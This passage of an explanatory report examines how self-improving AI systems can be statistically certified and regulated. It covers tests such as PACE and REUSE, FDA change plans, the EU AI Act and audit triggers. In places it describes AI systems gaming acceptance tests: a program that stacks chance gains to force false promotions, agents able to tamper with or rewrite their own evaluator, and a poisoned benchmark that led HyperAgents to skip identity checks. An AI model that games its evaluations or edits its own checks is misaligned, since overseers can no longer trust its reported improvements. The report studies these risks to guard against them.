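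| REUSE | The same, with one test set for the whole run | Nobody used the test set in development; the proposing program sees only which candidates passed | Validity with richer feedback, such as rounded scores |
| ALG 4 in SEA | None for the complete method | A known limit on how strongly a change shifts the tasks | That its parts, each valid alone, remain valid together |

All four tests also assume that the candidate cannot tamper with the evaluator. They are better suited to choosing which version to use than to choosing which versions to keep. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent had ancestors that scored lower than their own parents, and such a test would have kept those ancestors out of the archive.

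### What the tests prevent and what they miss

ZayxShawn tested PACE on small language models that solve school mathematics problems. Another model proposed edits to their instructions, and the acceptance rule accepted or rejected each edit based on results on the same 40 problems. In one experiment, the models' answers varied randomly and no large improvement was available. A rule that accepted any edit with a higher score accepted 13 to 21 edits per run. On 120 separate problems, 72% to 100% of those edits did not improve accuracy, and the weakest model lost 4.9 percentage points. PACE accepted at most one edit in every three runs, and accuracy stayed within about a point of where it started.

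In another experiment, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction that an edit could remove. PACE accepted only that edit. An ordinary paired test with a fixed sample size did equally well, so the experiment supports careful testing in general more than betting in particular. When the planted instruction did less harm, PACE recovered 14 of the 18 points available, while the simple rule recovered all 18. Each result comes from only three or five runs per model.

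Wu and colleagues measured the effect of a budget for the whole run. Their program chose how finely to divide an interval when calculating an integral, and they ran it 2,000 times for 40 rounds each. A rule that accepted any candidate ahead on eight test cases made at least one false promotion in 76.5% of runs. The budgeted rule made none, and its final settings solved 77.66% of the tasks, compared with 75.82% for the first rule, but it used almost nine times as many test cases. A 5% test for each candidate, with no budget for the run, also made no false promotions. It used fewer test cases than the budgeted rule, and its final settings solved marginally more tasks, at 77.68%.

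In a simulation with weaker improvements, the budget reduced the share of runs with a false promotion from 3.95% to 0.15%. It also reduced the number of useful changes per run from 1.30 to 0.32, and the final gain to about a quarter of what separate 5% tests achieved. Almost all the false promotions it prevented were of changes with no effect. Whether preventing them is worth the lost improvement depends on how much disruption an unnecessary change causes. A developer who can undo a change in a minute may prefer separate tests, while a bank that has to retrain its clerks and repeat its fixed tests after every change has more reason to use a budget.

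To show the method on a real learning system, Wu and colleagues trained an image classifier and proposed two changes to its learning rate. The first candidate beat its parent on 3,941 of 25,000 test draws and lost on 954, so they accepted it. The second had gained 0.43 points on development data, but in the test it won 401 draws and lost 405, so they kept its parent. They no longer count some earlier positive results, including one on a simulated lunar lander, as certified, because the published error bounds did not support them. When a developer reports an average gain, an auditor should look for the error bound and the rule for accepting changes.

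### How REUSE tests candidates on the same cases

Fresh test cases are expensive, so most developers reuse a benchmark. This creates a problem that neither a 5% test nor a simple error budget addresses. A program that sees its scores can learn which changes suit those particular cases, and each new candidate then arrives partly fitted to the test. REUSE limits what the program can learn. Each round works as follows:

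1. The proposing program creates up to K candidates. It may use development data freely, but all it knows about the test set is which earlier candidates passed.
2. For each candidate, REUSE counts the test cases that only the candidate gets right, n₊, and those that only the current version gets right, n₋.
3. It calculates the probability that a fair coin, tossed n₊ + n₋ times, would come up heads at least n₊ times. The candidate passes if this probability is at most half of its error allowance.
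4. If several candidates pass, REUSE promotes the one with the largest measured gain. It uses the other half of the allowance to calculate a gain that the new version almost certainly exceeds, and adds this figure to a running total for the auditor.
5. The proposing program learns which candidate won, or that none did.

The allowance follows from counting the ways in which the test set could have influenced the program. Before round t, with p earlier promotions, the promotions could have happened in any p of the t − 1 rounds, and each could have gone to any of K candidates. That gives C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ possible histories, where C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose p rounds from t − 1. Within any one history, the test cases have no further influence on the candidates. Sun and colleagues can therefore treat every candidate in every possible history as if someone had chosen it in advance,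 and divide the error budget α among them all:

δ = α × wₜ × vₚ / [C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ⁺¹].

The weights wₜ = 1/[t(t + 1)] and vₚ = 1/[(p + 1)(p + 2)] spread the budget over an unlimited number of rounds and promotions.

Take an error budget of 0.05 and eight candidates per round, and suppose that round 10 begins after two promotions. There are 36 × 64 = 2,304 possible histories and eight candidates in each. The allowance is

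δ = 0.05 × (1/110) × (1/12) / (36 × 8³) ≈ 0.000000002,

or about 2 in a billion per candidate.

Sun and colleagues also estimate the smallest gain that such a test can reliably detect. If the two versions get different results on a share d of the cases, and the test set has n cases, it is about

√(2 × d × ln(2/δ) / n).

With d = 10%, this comes to about 4.5 percentage points on 2,000 cases and 2.0 points on 10,000. The versions would differ on about 200 of the 2,000 cases, and the candidate would have to win at least 143 of those, compared with 113 in a single test at the 5% level. A candidate whose true gain is exactly 4.5 points would still fail about one time in three, because its measured gain varies with the sample.

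Many current benchmarks are too small for this method. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests even its strongest agents on only 200 coding tasks. If two agents got different results on 20 of those tasks and the new agent did better on all 20, the probability of it doing so by luck would be about one in a million, far above the allowed 2 in a billion.

### The forest experiment

Sun and colleagues compared REUSE with other rules on Covertype, a dataset for predicting which type of tree covers a piece of land. A language model proposed up to eight changes per round to a program that recognises one of the types. They did 30 runs of 200 rounds for each rule and each size of test set. To count false promotions, they measured every accepted change on 50,000 examples that none of the rules had used. The table gives the final gains in percentage points over the original program.

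| Rule | False promotions, 2,000 cases | Final gain, 2,000 cases | False promotions, 10,000 cases | Final gain, 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 8, if ahead | 75 of 390 | 7.04 | 71 | 7.19 |
| Each candidate at 5% ("PACE-style") | 4 of 193 | 6.45 | 3 | 7.23 |
| Budget split equally over 1,600 tests | 0 of 38 | 2.35 | 0 | 6.90 |
| REUSE | 0 of 97 | 7.02 | 0 | 7.19 |

The simple rule made 75 false promotions and REUSE made none, but both reached the same final gain because most of the false promotions did little harm. REUSE therefore has no advantage here for a developer who cares only about the final score, but avoiding false promotions matters to an auditor who has to vouch for each accepted change.

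REUSE had an advantage in the comparison because it alone let the language model improve a draft on 20,000 development examples and submitted the draft for testing only once it was clearly ahead there. In a follow-up of ten runs with 2,000 test cases, REUSE used the test set an average of 4.3 times in 200 rounds. The formula counts only those tests, with K = 1 for a single submitted draft, so a fourth test after three promotions has an allowance of about 1 in 8,000. With eight candidates tested in every round, the allowance in round 200 after three promotions would be about 1 in 10¹⁷. When Sun and colleagues instead tested the most promising candidate in every round, REUSE made 30 promotions in 30 runs on 2,000 cases, down from 97. Much of its final gain therefore probably comes from screening drafts on the development examples, which the other rules could have done too.

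The rule labelled PACE-style is also a stand-in. It uses a fixed sample and doesn't bet or stop early, so its four false promotions don't measure how PACE itself performs. The equal split made no false promotions either, although it ignores how earlier results shape later candidates. In this experiment, therefore, counting histories prevented no error that a simpler budget would have allowed. The theorem is still a reason to count them, since a program that adapted more effectively to the test set could get false promotions past the equal split.

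The test itself prevented errors. Sun and colleagues ran ten more trials with only 500 development examples and a looser screen, so that poor drafts would reach the test. REUSE rejected all nine drafts that brought no improvement. A version that accepted every submitted draft wrongly promoted six.

These results come from one classification task, one proposing model and a program with a few adjustable settings. Improvements of several points were available, and REUSE could detect them. A coding agent that improves by half a point at a time might never pass, and collecting 10,000 coding tasks would cost far more than collecting 10,000 records of land. Thirty runs without a false promotion are also too few to confirm the 5% limit by experiment, because they are compatible with a true rate of up to about 9.5% per run. Confidence in the limit has to come from the proof and from checking that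 its assumptions hold. An auditor can check the logs for any way test-set scores could have reached the proposing program, including through a developer who saw them and adjusted the program's instructions.

### Why the range of reachable versions must stay limited

A version of the bank's generator that only stored correct replies to the 2,000 test letters would score 100% but be useless for any other letter. If a system can change itself into anything, it can become such a version, so a high score on a fixed test set proves little. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, a theoretical paper by Charles Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), generalizes this point. Guarantees that hold for any distribution of tasks are possible only if the set of versions a system can reach stays bounded relative to the amount of data.

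A standard inequality shows the size of the effect. Suppose the developers choose in advance a list of N possible versions and want every version's test score to lie within 5 points of its true score, with 95% confidence. It is enough to have

n = ln(2N / 0.05) / (2 × 0.05²)

test cases. A thousand versions need about 2,100 cases, and a million need about 3,500, so a long list is affordable. But a program 1,000 characters long, with 100 possible characters in each position, can take 100¹⁰⁰⁰ forms, which would need about 920,000 cases. If the program may grow without limit, no fixed number of cases is enough. For sets of versions that nobody can count, statisticians use other measures of how flexibly the versions can fit data, but the same principle applies.

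REUSE satisfies this condition without limiting the length of the code. In the worked case, the proposing program can write anything, but the test set can produce only 2,304 possible histories. The program could write a lookup table, but it lacks the answers to fill it. If a developer also gives it the scores, the number of possible histories rises enormously and the calculation no longer holds.

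Even accept-or-reject decisions leak some information about the test set. Sun and colleagues construct a program that attaches changes with no effect to small real improvements. Each acceptance reveals that the ineffective change happens to do well on the test set. The program later combines these changes into a single candidate, which accumulates their chance gains on the test set despite having no true gain. For one class of acceptance rules, they prove that such a program can almost certainly force a false promotion unless the evidence required grows quickly enough with the number of earlier promotions. The proof uses graded scores, and REUSE's pass-or-fail test lies just outside the class, but the result suggests that the strictness of REUSE's formula is at least partly necessary.

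Another option is to draw fresh test cases after each candidate is written, so that it can't have been fitted to them. The Statistical Gödel Machine does this, but its shrinking budget limits how many changes it can accept. Wu and colleagues prove that if each test can supply only a bounded amount of evidence and the tests' risk levels add up to a fixed total, the system will accept only finitely many changes, even if it runs forever. The result doesn't predict when the last acceptance will come. With 512 test cases per candidate, the bound on the expected number of acceptances is 2⁵¹² times the budget, which is far beyond anything practical. Still, developers using this method can't promise both endless improvement and a fixed lifetime risk.

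### When the score or the tasks change

All these guarantees apply only to one score on one distribution of tasks. If version 4 of the generator beat version 3 in February, and the bank's categories or the mix of letters change in March, version 4 may then be worse than version 3. The developers have to compare the two again after such a change and issue a new certificate.

Certificates from before and after a change of score can't be combined. If version 4 beat version 3 on the old score and version 5 beats version 4 on the new one, it is still unknown whether version 5 beats version 3 on either score. A direct comparison can answer that. Sun and colleagues provide a direct test for REUSE that compares the latest version with the original and has its own error budget. The test can also give a tighter estimate of total progress than adding up the minimum gains from each promotion.

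Developers are also tempted to start a new error budget when they adopt a new score. If the bank revised its categories every month and allowed a 5% risk each time, the chance of at least one false promotion in a year could reach 60%. Wu and colleagues warn that restarting the budget without a separate argument loses the original lifetime guarantee. The bank could continue the old schedule, with increasingly strict tests, or state that each certificate covers only one month.

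If a system has no objective, its developers cannot certify that a change improves it. They could still test whether the change makes a fixed kind of harm more common, such as the generator misinforming customers. But if they accept any change that is "no more than half a point worse" than the version before it, ten successive changes can add up to a loss of five points. Wu and colleagues cite Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021), who study this gradual decline in medical prediction models as "bio-creep". Comparing every candidate with the original version as well as the latest one prevents it. ALG 4 has the same weakness if its developers set a tolerance above zero, because it compares each candidate only with its predecessor.

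Testing is harder when a change to the system also changes the tasks it receives. Suppose 80% of letters to the bank are simple and 20% are disputes. The current version answers 95% of simple letters and 60% of disputes correctly, or 88% overall. A new version raises these rates to 97% and 64%, or 90.4% overall. But the new version offers settlements more readily, so more customers start disputes, which grow to 40% of letters. Its overall rate is then 0.6 × 97% + 0.4 × 64% = 83.8%. The bank may still want the new version because it is better at both kinds of letter, but a certificate of at least 88% correct replies would be false.

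Sengupta's ALG 4 tries to allow for such shifts. It runs both versions on the same tasks and calculates

(lower bound on the average gain) − ε × W,

and accepts the change if the result is no lower than minus the tolerance. W is the distance between the two versions' scores, meaning the average amount by which one would have to move one set of scores to turn it into the other. For pass-or-fail scores, W is simply the difference between the pass rates. The number ε is supposed to express how strongly a change in the system shifts its tasks.

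In the bank's case W is 2.4 points, but the shift lowers the new version's rate by 6.6 points, from 90.4% to 83.8%. ε would have to be 2.75 for the correction to subtract that much. With no tolerance, the rule would then reject every change, because W is never smaller than the measured gain and any ε of 1 or more cancels the whole gain. The formula can also correct too little. If a new version got the same scores as the old one on the test letters, W and the correction would both be zero, even if the new version's replies doubled the number of disputes.

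The correction fails in this example because it compares scores only on the old tasks. Sengupta takes ε from a theory in which it limits how far the data can move for a given change in the system, but the correction multiplies it by a difference in scores instead. Sengupta acknowledges that the complete method has no proof of safety and depends on a known limit for ε. ALG 4 also widens its margin of error when the current version's scores show a trend over time, but Sengupta calls this a heuristic because the mathematics behind it assumes that the trend comes from outside the system.

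SEA's experiments don't settle the matter. Sengupta reports that, in single runs with two strong language models, the system solved four or five more of 52 coding tasks. Those runs left out ALG 4 because it took too long. Researchers could first test the correction in a simulator where each change shifts the tasks by a known amount, counting how often ALG 4 accepts a change that lowers the score after the shift.

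The bank could measure the shift directly by giving the new version to a few randomly chosen branches for a month and scoring each branch on the letters it then receives. The two versions would no longer answer the same letters, so the comparison would need many more letters than a paired test. The trial would also expose real customers to a version that had not yet passed, so the developers should first run the paired test on old letters and check the fixed limits.

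## Approving future changes in advance under law and standards

The bank can find out whether a new version of its generator works by trying it in a few branches for a month, but in regulated fields a developer may also need permission to release a new version. Regulators have traditionally approved one version at a time. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a medical device at a single point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged in use.

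Getting a new approval for every update is slow and expensive, so manufacturers delay updates. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (González, Fuchs and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that only 2% of FDA-approved AI devices had reported an update with new data. It also reports that in July 2023 only seven of 35 European certification bodies offered an audit within a year. Leaving a model unchanged is risky too, because scanners and patients change. Regulators in the US and the EU therefore let developers describe some changes in advance and make them later without a new approval.

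### Change plans for US medical devices

The American version is the predetermined change control plan, which a manufacturer submits with the device. FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends three parts. The *description of modifications* sets out the changes the manufacturer intends to make. The *modification protocol* explains how it will develop, test and release them, including the pass marks. The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks. Guerrieri's slides for the agency, *FDA Perspective* (2025), add that the assessment should cover each change individually and all changes together.

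The version that this guidance replaced, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), contains a procedure for using an authorised plan:

1. The manufacturer checks whether the plan lists the change.
2. It develops and tests the change as the protocol prescribes.
3. If the change is on the list and passes, the manufacturer documents it and releases it without a new application.
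4. If the change is on the list but the manufacturer can't follow the protocol, or the change misses a pass mark, it will probably need a new application.
5. If the change is not on the list, the ordinary rules apply, and a significant change will probably need a new application too.

If a manufacturer departs from its plan, its device can become adulterated and misbranded under US law, which makes selling it illegal. Revising the plan generally requires a new application, so a system can't use its plan to widen its own permissions.

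A predetermined change control plan may include updates that software applies automatically, which the FDA calls continuous learning. But the planned changes must be specific, which is an obstacle for a self-modifying system. In a 2024 draft for medical devices in general, the agency asked manufacturers to list each modification and give the reason for it (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices*, 2024). *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* warns that an authorised plan is not blanket permission for autonomous learning, new uses or unrestricted replacement of the model.

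The FDA authorised such a plan along with the original version of Fibresolve, a program that helps doctors diagnose a form of lung scarring without surgery. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes a later update under that plan. The retrained version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) as the original. No patient's data could appear in both the training and the test sets. The developers also had to show that the new version was not meaningfully worse than the previous one for any of the patient subgroups they assessed. Keeping the original targets limits how far bio-creep can lower the device's performance.

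Few manufacturers use predetermined change control plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) studied devices from 2023 to 2025 in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* and found that most makers of AI devices had no such plan, according to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. IntuitionLabs, a vendor, puts the share of new AI clearances with a plan at 10.2% by 2025 in its *FDA approved AI medical devices list*. It takes the number from a consultancy, so it is only a rough indication.

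### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

In the EU, whether a change needs a new assessment depends partly on the system's *intended purpose*, which is the use that the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Under Article 3(23) of the AI Act, a later change is a *substantial modification* if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or changes the intended purpose. A high-risk system, such as one that scores people's creditworthiness, needs a new conformity assessment after such a modification.

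An intended purpose gives an auditor something fixed to check even when the system's objective is unclear, but it is only what the provider declared, and the system may do something else. Suppose the bank bought its generator to draft letters, and the drafts began to recommend which customers should get a larger overdraft. The declared purpose would still be letter writing, but clerks who followed the recommendations would be using the generator for something close to credit scoring, and the bank could discover this only by reading the drafts.

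Article 43(4) is the European counterpart of the change plan. When a high-risk system keeps learning after release, changes to the system and its performance do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the description must be. This gives a provider more freedom than the American guidance does, but less certainty that an authority will accept its description. For credit scoring and most other listed uses, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so perhaps no one outside the company will read the planned changes before the system goes on sale.

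Article 15(4) also requires developers of systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and to counteract any such feedback loop. Suppose 1,000 chest scans include 100 with a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. A classifier flags 90 of these, and radiologists, who look less carefully at unflagged scans, catch five of the other ten. Hospital records then show only 95 embolisms, so the classifier appears to find 94.7% of them (90 of 95), although its true rate is 90%. If the manufacturer retrains the classifier on these records, it will learn from five embolism scans labeled as healthy. To avoid this, the manufacturer can have radiologists label the scans without seeing the classifier's output.

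*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) simulated a feedback loop in a program that screens a bank's customers. Analysts reviewed every case the program flagged but only 5% of the cases it cleared, so they saw its false alarms but few of its misses. One version accepted any change that reduced the errors analysts saw. In one setting, it ended up missing an average of 79.7% of the cases it should have flagged, while its false-alarm rate was as low as a correctly updated program's.

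The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the start of these duties. Akhtyamov gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for credit scoring. The National Law Review's July 2026 article "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" also gives a second date, 2 August 2028, for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

The technical standards are also late. The draft closest to this subject, prEN 18286, covers the quality management system, which is the set of procedures a provider uses to control its work, including changes. *AI Agents Under EU Law* reports that this draft completed its public enquiry in January 2026, while the drafts on risk, accuracy and cybersecurity had not yet reached that stage. The European standards bodies were aiming to finish in the fourth quarter of 2026. Following a harmonised standard gives a provider a legal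 presumption of conformity only once the EU has published a reference to the standard in its Official Journal, so following the draft doesn't give that presumption. Even following the finished standard can't establish that a particular change was good, because the standard will cover the provider's procedures.

### The compute test for modified models

Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, such as the language model inside the bank's generator. A company that modifies somebody else's model may take on a model provider's duties for its modification. Under an indicative test in the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, the company becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original model. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the limit is 10²⁵. If the company can't find out or estimate the original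 figure, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model counts as posing systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. The 10²⁵ figure comes from the Act, and the 10²³ figure from the guidelines themselves.

The test is easy to apply to retraining, but it misses changes to the harness. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine improved by rewriting its harness and never trained its language model. A system can therefore pass the test even though it has changed, so an auditor must still check the complete system for substantial modification.

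### Why aviation keeps models frozen

Aviation regulators have been stricter. EASA's second concept paper on machine learning, from 2024, covers models that developers train beforehand and freeze for approval, and provides no way to approve models that learn in operation. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance treats "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, and "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use, as separate problems.

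In aviation, certification evidence applies to an identified version of a system. If 200 aircraft each learned from their own flights, the fleet would soon contain 200 versions, and the tests done before approval would not cover any of them. A harmful update could also affect a flight before an engineer had examined the update. The manufacturer can still use an airline's data to improve the model by retraining it on the ground and submitting the result as a design change. This approach rules out systems that rewrite themselves in flight, but developers can still use an open-ended search to design the next frozen version.

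### Writing two change plans

A medical image classifier suits a change plan because its manufacturer knows in advance what it will want to change. The table outlines a plan for a classifier that looks for embolisms, followed by an attempt at the same plan for a self-modifying coding agent, like the Darwin Gödel Machine, that repairs software for a hospital supplier. Neither the FDA's device rules nor the EU's high-risk rules would normally apply to the agent, but whether they apply would become a practical question if the agent maintained the classifier's code.

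| Field | Image classifier | Coding agent | Limit that could fill a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Mark adult chest scans with a suspected embolism for urgent reading | Repair faults in the supplier's software | None needed |
| List of changes | Retrain on new scans; move the alarm threshold between 0.3 and 0.5; accept two named scanner models | Unknown, because the agent invents them | Named files, permitted types of edit, maximum length |
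| Reason for each change | Patients, scanners and disease patterns change | Unknown until the agent proposes the edit | A person approves the stated reason before release |
| Test data | Scans from new patients, labelled by two radiologists who can't see the output | Repair tasks that the agent has never seen | None needed |
| Method | Same network and training code, run by engineers | The agent edits its own code | Fixed language model and selection rule |
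| Pass marks | Sensitivity above 89%, specificity above 85%, also for each scanner | More tasks solved, and few old tasks newly failed | None for the chosen score; other effects go untested |
| Risk of each change | More missed embolisms or more false alarms | Impossible to assess before the edit exists | Worst case within the agent's permissions |
| Combined risk | Compare each release with the original | Unknown, because edits can interact | A limit on edits between comparisons with the original |
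| Release | Notify hospitals; keep the old version ready | The same | None needed |

The classifier's pass marks need enough data to support them. Suppose the retrained version finds 460 of 500 embolisms, or 92%. The lower limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is

0.92 − 1.645 × √(0.92 × 0.08 / 500) ≈ 90.0%,

which clears the mark of 89%. If only 50 of those embolisms came from one of the new scanners and the classifier found 46 of them, its rate there would also be 92%, but the lower limit would be only 85.7%. To pass for that scanner with the same rate, the manufacturer would need about 220 scans with an embolism.

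The manufacturer must also decide in advance how to handle conflicting results. González and colleagues recommend fixing the metrics, their relative weights and the statistical tests before approval, along with what to do if a new version is better for some patients and worse for others. Otherwise the manufacturer could choose the most flattering interpretation after seeing the results.

No one can fill in the list of changes, the reasons or the risks for the coding agent, because its next edit depends on failures that haven't happened yet. Under the definition in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a self-evolving agent decides when and what to change without human approval of each step. If the agent can also rewrite the procedure by which it changes, the method field will be out of date after the first such edit.

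A rule can replace the list if an auditor can use it to decide whether any given edit falls inside the plan. "Edits of at most 200 lines to the tools folder" is such a rule, but it permits a one-line edit that removes a safety check. The supplier can limit the damage by denying the agent access to patients' data and to the software that hospitals are running. The auditor can then work out the worst harm the agent could do directly, but not the worst harm from a faulty repair that passes the tests and reaches a hospital.

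US regulators haven't settled how much a rule of this kind can replace. Guerrieri says it is still an open question how specific a plan can be for mental health devices that use generative AI, and what limits it would need to set on automatic updates.

### Stretching the plan to self-evolving systems

Some researchers want self-evolving systems even in regulated fields. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a medical agent that improves itself within guardrails as the field's goal, although it describes clinical self-evolution as an aspiration, not a solved capability. Akhtyamov proposes a way to fit a self-evolving system into the planned-change route. The language model's weights stay fixed, and only the harness may change, within a fixed set of permitted edits. Each change must pass an acceptance test that the agent can't alter, and the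 decision is recorded before release. The provider could then describe the permitted edits and the test in the technical documentation that Article 43(4) requires.

In Akhtyamov's simulation, the screening program checks the owners of companies. At first it should flag a listed owner who holds at least 25% of a company. The supervisor then reinterprets the rule, for example by raising the threshold or by counting ownership through a chain of companies, and the program has to adapt. A change passes if it meets two conditions:

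1. It reduces the kind of error that prompted it, by a margin whose 95% lower limit is above zero.
2. It spoils at most 0.5% of the past cases that the current version gets right.

One proposal was to stop flagging people on official sanctions-type lists. On past cases, this removed 287 false alarms and added four. But it also turned 864 of 6,696 correct decisions (12.9%) into errors, so the proposal failed the test.

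Over 90 runs, the test accepted 144 of 7,449 proposed changes, and none of those 144 increased the error on a second set of past cases. When a check of visible errors replaced the test, the program accepted 550 changes, and 309 of them were harmful. Akhtyamov acknowledges that a change that passed on the first set would almost always pass on the second, because both sets came from the same stream of cases and were labeled by the same rule. The comparison with the weaker check is better evidence that the test helps.

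When the objective changed in the simulation but past cases were still labelled under the old interpretation, the test rejected all 8,490 proposals, including 470 that were the exactly correct program. A person therefore has to write the new interpretation as a rule and use it to relabel the old cases. A change plan can name that person and require a review of the rule, but it can't contain an interpretation that the supervisor hasn't issued yet. If the person gets the rule wrong, the program will adapt to the mistake.

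A strict limit can also block good changes. In the hardest setting, the program recovered in only five of ten runs, because the correct replacement altered many decisions and random errors pushed it over the 0.5% limit. Raising the limit to 1% let it recover in all ten, without any harmful changes. A provider that wants this flexibility must state in the plan how the limit will be set, since loosening it after a rejection would defeat the purpose of the test.

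Akhtyamov's results don't carry over directly to the coding agent, because they didn't involve a language model. The program followed fixed rules, and a random search picked changes from a menu that already contained the right one. The menu offered two types of ownership check, seven library thresholds and five categories of listed person that the program could include or leave out, which makes 2 × 7 × 2⁵ = 448 combinations, plus some intermediate thresholds. An assessor could list them all, so the menu is close to an ordinary change plan. The Darwin Gödel Machine writes new code, such as its method of picking the best of several attempts. A menu would have included that method only if somebody had already thought of it.

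A supplier can keep such inventions by giving up some of the automation. The agent may rewrite itself freely in an isolated workspace, and people then review one finished version and submit it for approval as a frozen product. Aviation could use such a search this way. The supplier doesn't have to list future edits, but every release takes as long as an ordinary approval.

US banking rules don't yet offer a better way to approve changes in advance. Regulators replaced their guidance on model risk in April 2026, but according to Akhtyamov, the new guidance doesn't cover generative or agentic AI.

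### Reassessment and the case for refusal

Others would rely less on the initial approval. *Architecting AgentOps Needs CHANGE* (2026) argues that certifying the reliability of a continuously learning agent once, at deployment, is not enough. In *Beyond P-Values*, Chakraborty (2026) wants regulators to require medical AI developers to keep showing that their systems stay within set risk limits. Developers with stable systems would face fewer reviews.

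Chakraborty illustrates the idea with a simulated model that predicts patients' risks over twelve months. The model's ability to rank patients by risk stayed the same, so a standard accuracy check would have shown no problem. But the gap between its predicted probabilities and the real ones grew from 0.02 to 0.12, and by month six its risk measures had crossed their safety limits. Because the example is simulated, it doesn't show how often this happens.

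Reassessment could catch effects the plan left out, but only after the system has been in use. If the coding agent accepted one edit a day and an assessor came every six months, about 180 edits would take effect between visits. Reassessment therefore needs an acceptance test alongside it, and assessors who can judge that test. They would have to check whether the agent can reach the evaluator, whether repeated testing has used up the error budget, and which ancestors a version inherited its code from. Few assessors of medical products or credit models have had to do this, and the waiting times González and colleagues describe suggest that Europe was short even of assessors with ordinary skills.

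*AI Agents Under EU Law* takes the strictest position, concluding that providers can't lawfully place a high-risk agent on the EU market if its behaviour drifts in ways they can't trace. If a provider can't tell whether the agent is still within the range of behaviour that was assessed, it can't show that human oversight, accuracy or logging still meet the Act's requirements. The paper described this as the current legal position in April 2026, but the Omnibus has since postponed the duties on which that position relies.

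The paper also explains why the older product rules are hard to apply. Under the Commission's Blue Guide, a non-binding handbook on EU product law, a software update makes a product new only if all three of these conditions hold:

- It changes the product's functions, type or performance in a way that the original risk assessment did not anticipate.
- It changes the hazard or raises the risk.
- Somebody then supplies the modified product or puts it into service.

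An agent that drifts as its memory accumulates may never have an identifiable update, and nobody supplies it again after it changes. The coding agent is easier to handle because each change to its code can be a numbered version with a release date.

The refusal applies to untraceable drift, so a provider can avoid it by making the drift traceable. The paper's minimum is to save the agent's tools, memory and rules at set intervals, compare its behaviour with the assessed baseline, detect drift beyond a fixed threshold, and have a written procedure for deciding when a change is substantial. A coding agent with numbered versions and a protected acceptance test could meet much of this minimum, but it could still be unsafe because a fully recorded edit can be a bad one. Refusal is justified for high-risk uses when an agent can rewrite its own acceptance test, since the provider then can't promise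 that any later change will meet the conditions in the plan.

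## Deciding when a certificate has lapsed

A certificate can lapse even if the agent can't touch its own acceptance test. For example, the bank's generator might collect misleading notes in its memory, or clerks might start using it for mortgage arrears. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and other physical machines, warns that changes in software, tools, task scope or human behaviour can make a well-supported claim lapse during use. It adds that nobody can presume the old evidence is still valid after a material change. Somebody therefore has to decide which changes are material, preferably before any happen.

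### Triggers for a new audit

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) requires reassessment of US military AI systems at regular intervals, after major changes, and when someone identifies an unanticipated risk. It leaves each developer to define "major". An auditor of the bank's generator could ask whether the old tests still measure what they did before. If they do, rerunning the relevant ones is enough. If the change has altered the tests themselves, or taken the generator outside the scope of the certificate, the claim is void.

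| Trigger | Targeted retesting is enough if | The claim is void if |
|---|---|---|
| Edit to the evaluator | Never | Always |
| Edit to a prompt | The generator still does the same task | The new prompt gives it a different task |
| New memory entries | The fixed tests give similar results with and without them | The tests show a harm rate above the limit |
| New or updated tool | The generator's permissions stay the same | The tool gives access that the certificate rules out |
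| Edit to the descriptor | The software still recognises planted examples of unfamiliar drafts | It lets them pass as familiar |
| New users or tasks | They fall within the stated scope but were rare in the tests | They fall outside it |
| Incident | The claim already allows for harm of that kind and frequency | The incident disproves an assumption |
| New kind of output | Its share stays under the cap on unfamiliar drafts | Its share exceeded the cap before anyone noticed |
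| Expiry date | Never | Always |

Even fixing a bug in the evaluator voids the claim, because the old scores came from the faulty version. The new audit may take little work if the bank has kept the drafts and can score them again. An incident is harder to classify. If a certificate allows 1% of 20,000 drafts to misinform customers, that is 200 drafts, so one such draft does not disprove its claim. But a single letter that the generator sent without a clerk would void the certificate, because it states that the generator cannot contact customers.

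The damage from a faulty evaluator can also persist after the evaluator is corrected. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao et al., 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno (2026) on HyperAgents, the system that can change its own improvement procedure. Some poisoned benchmark tasks involved websites that could not prove their identity in the usual way. The system responded by adding an instruction to skip identity checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. The auditor therefore has to retest the descendants of any version that a faulty evaluator selected.

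If the improvement procedure itself changes, testing the current version is not enough, because the change affects versions that don't exist yet. Pu and colleagues recommend paired continuations. The auditor copies the system, lets one copy continue with the old procedure and the other with the new one on equal budgets, and compares the versions they produce.

### Evidence that agents drift without retraining

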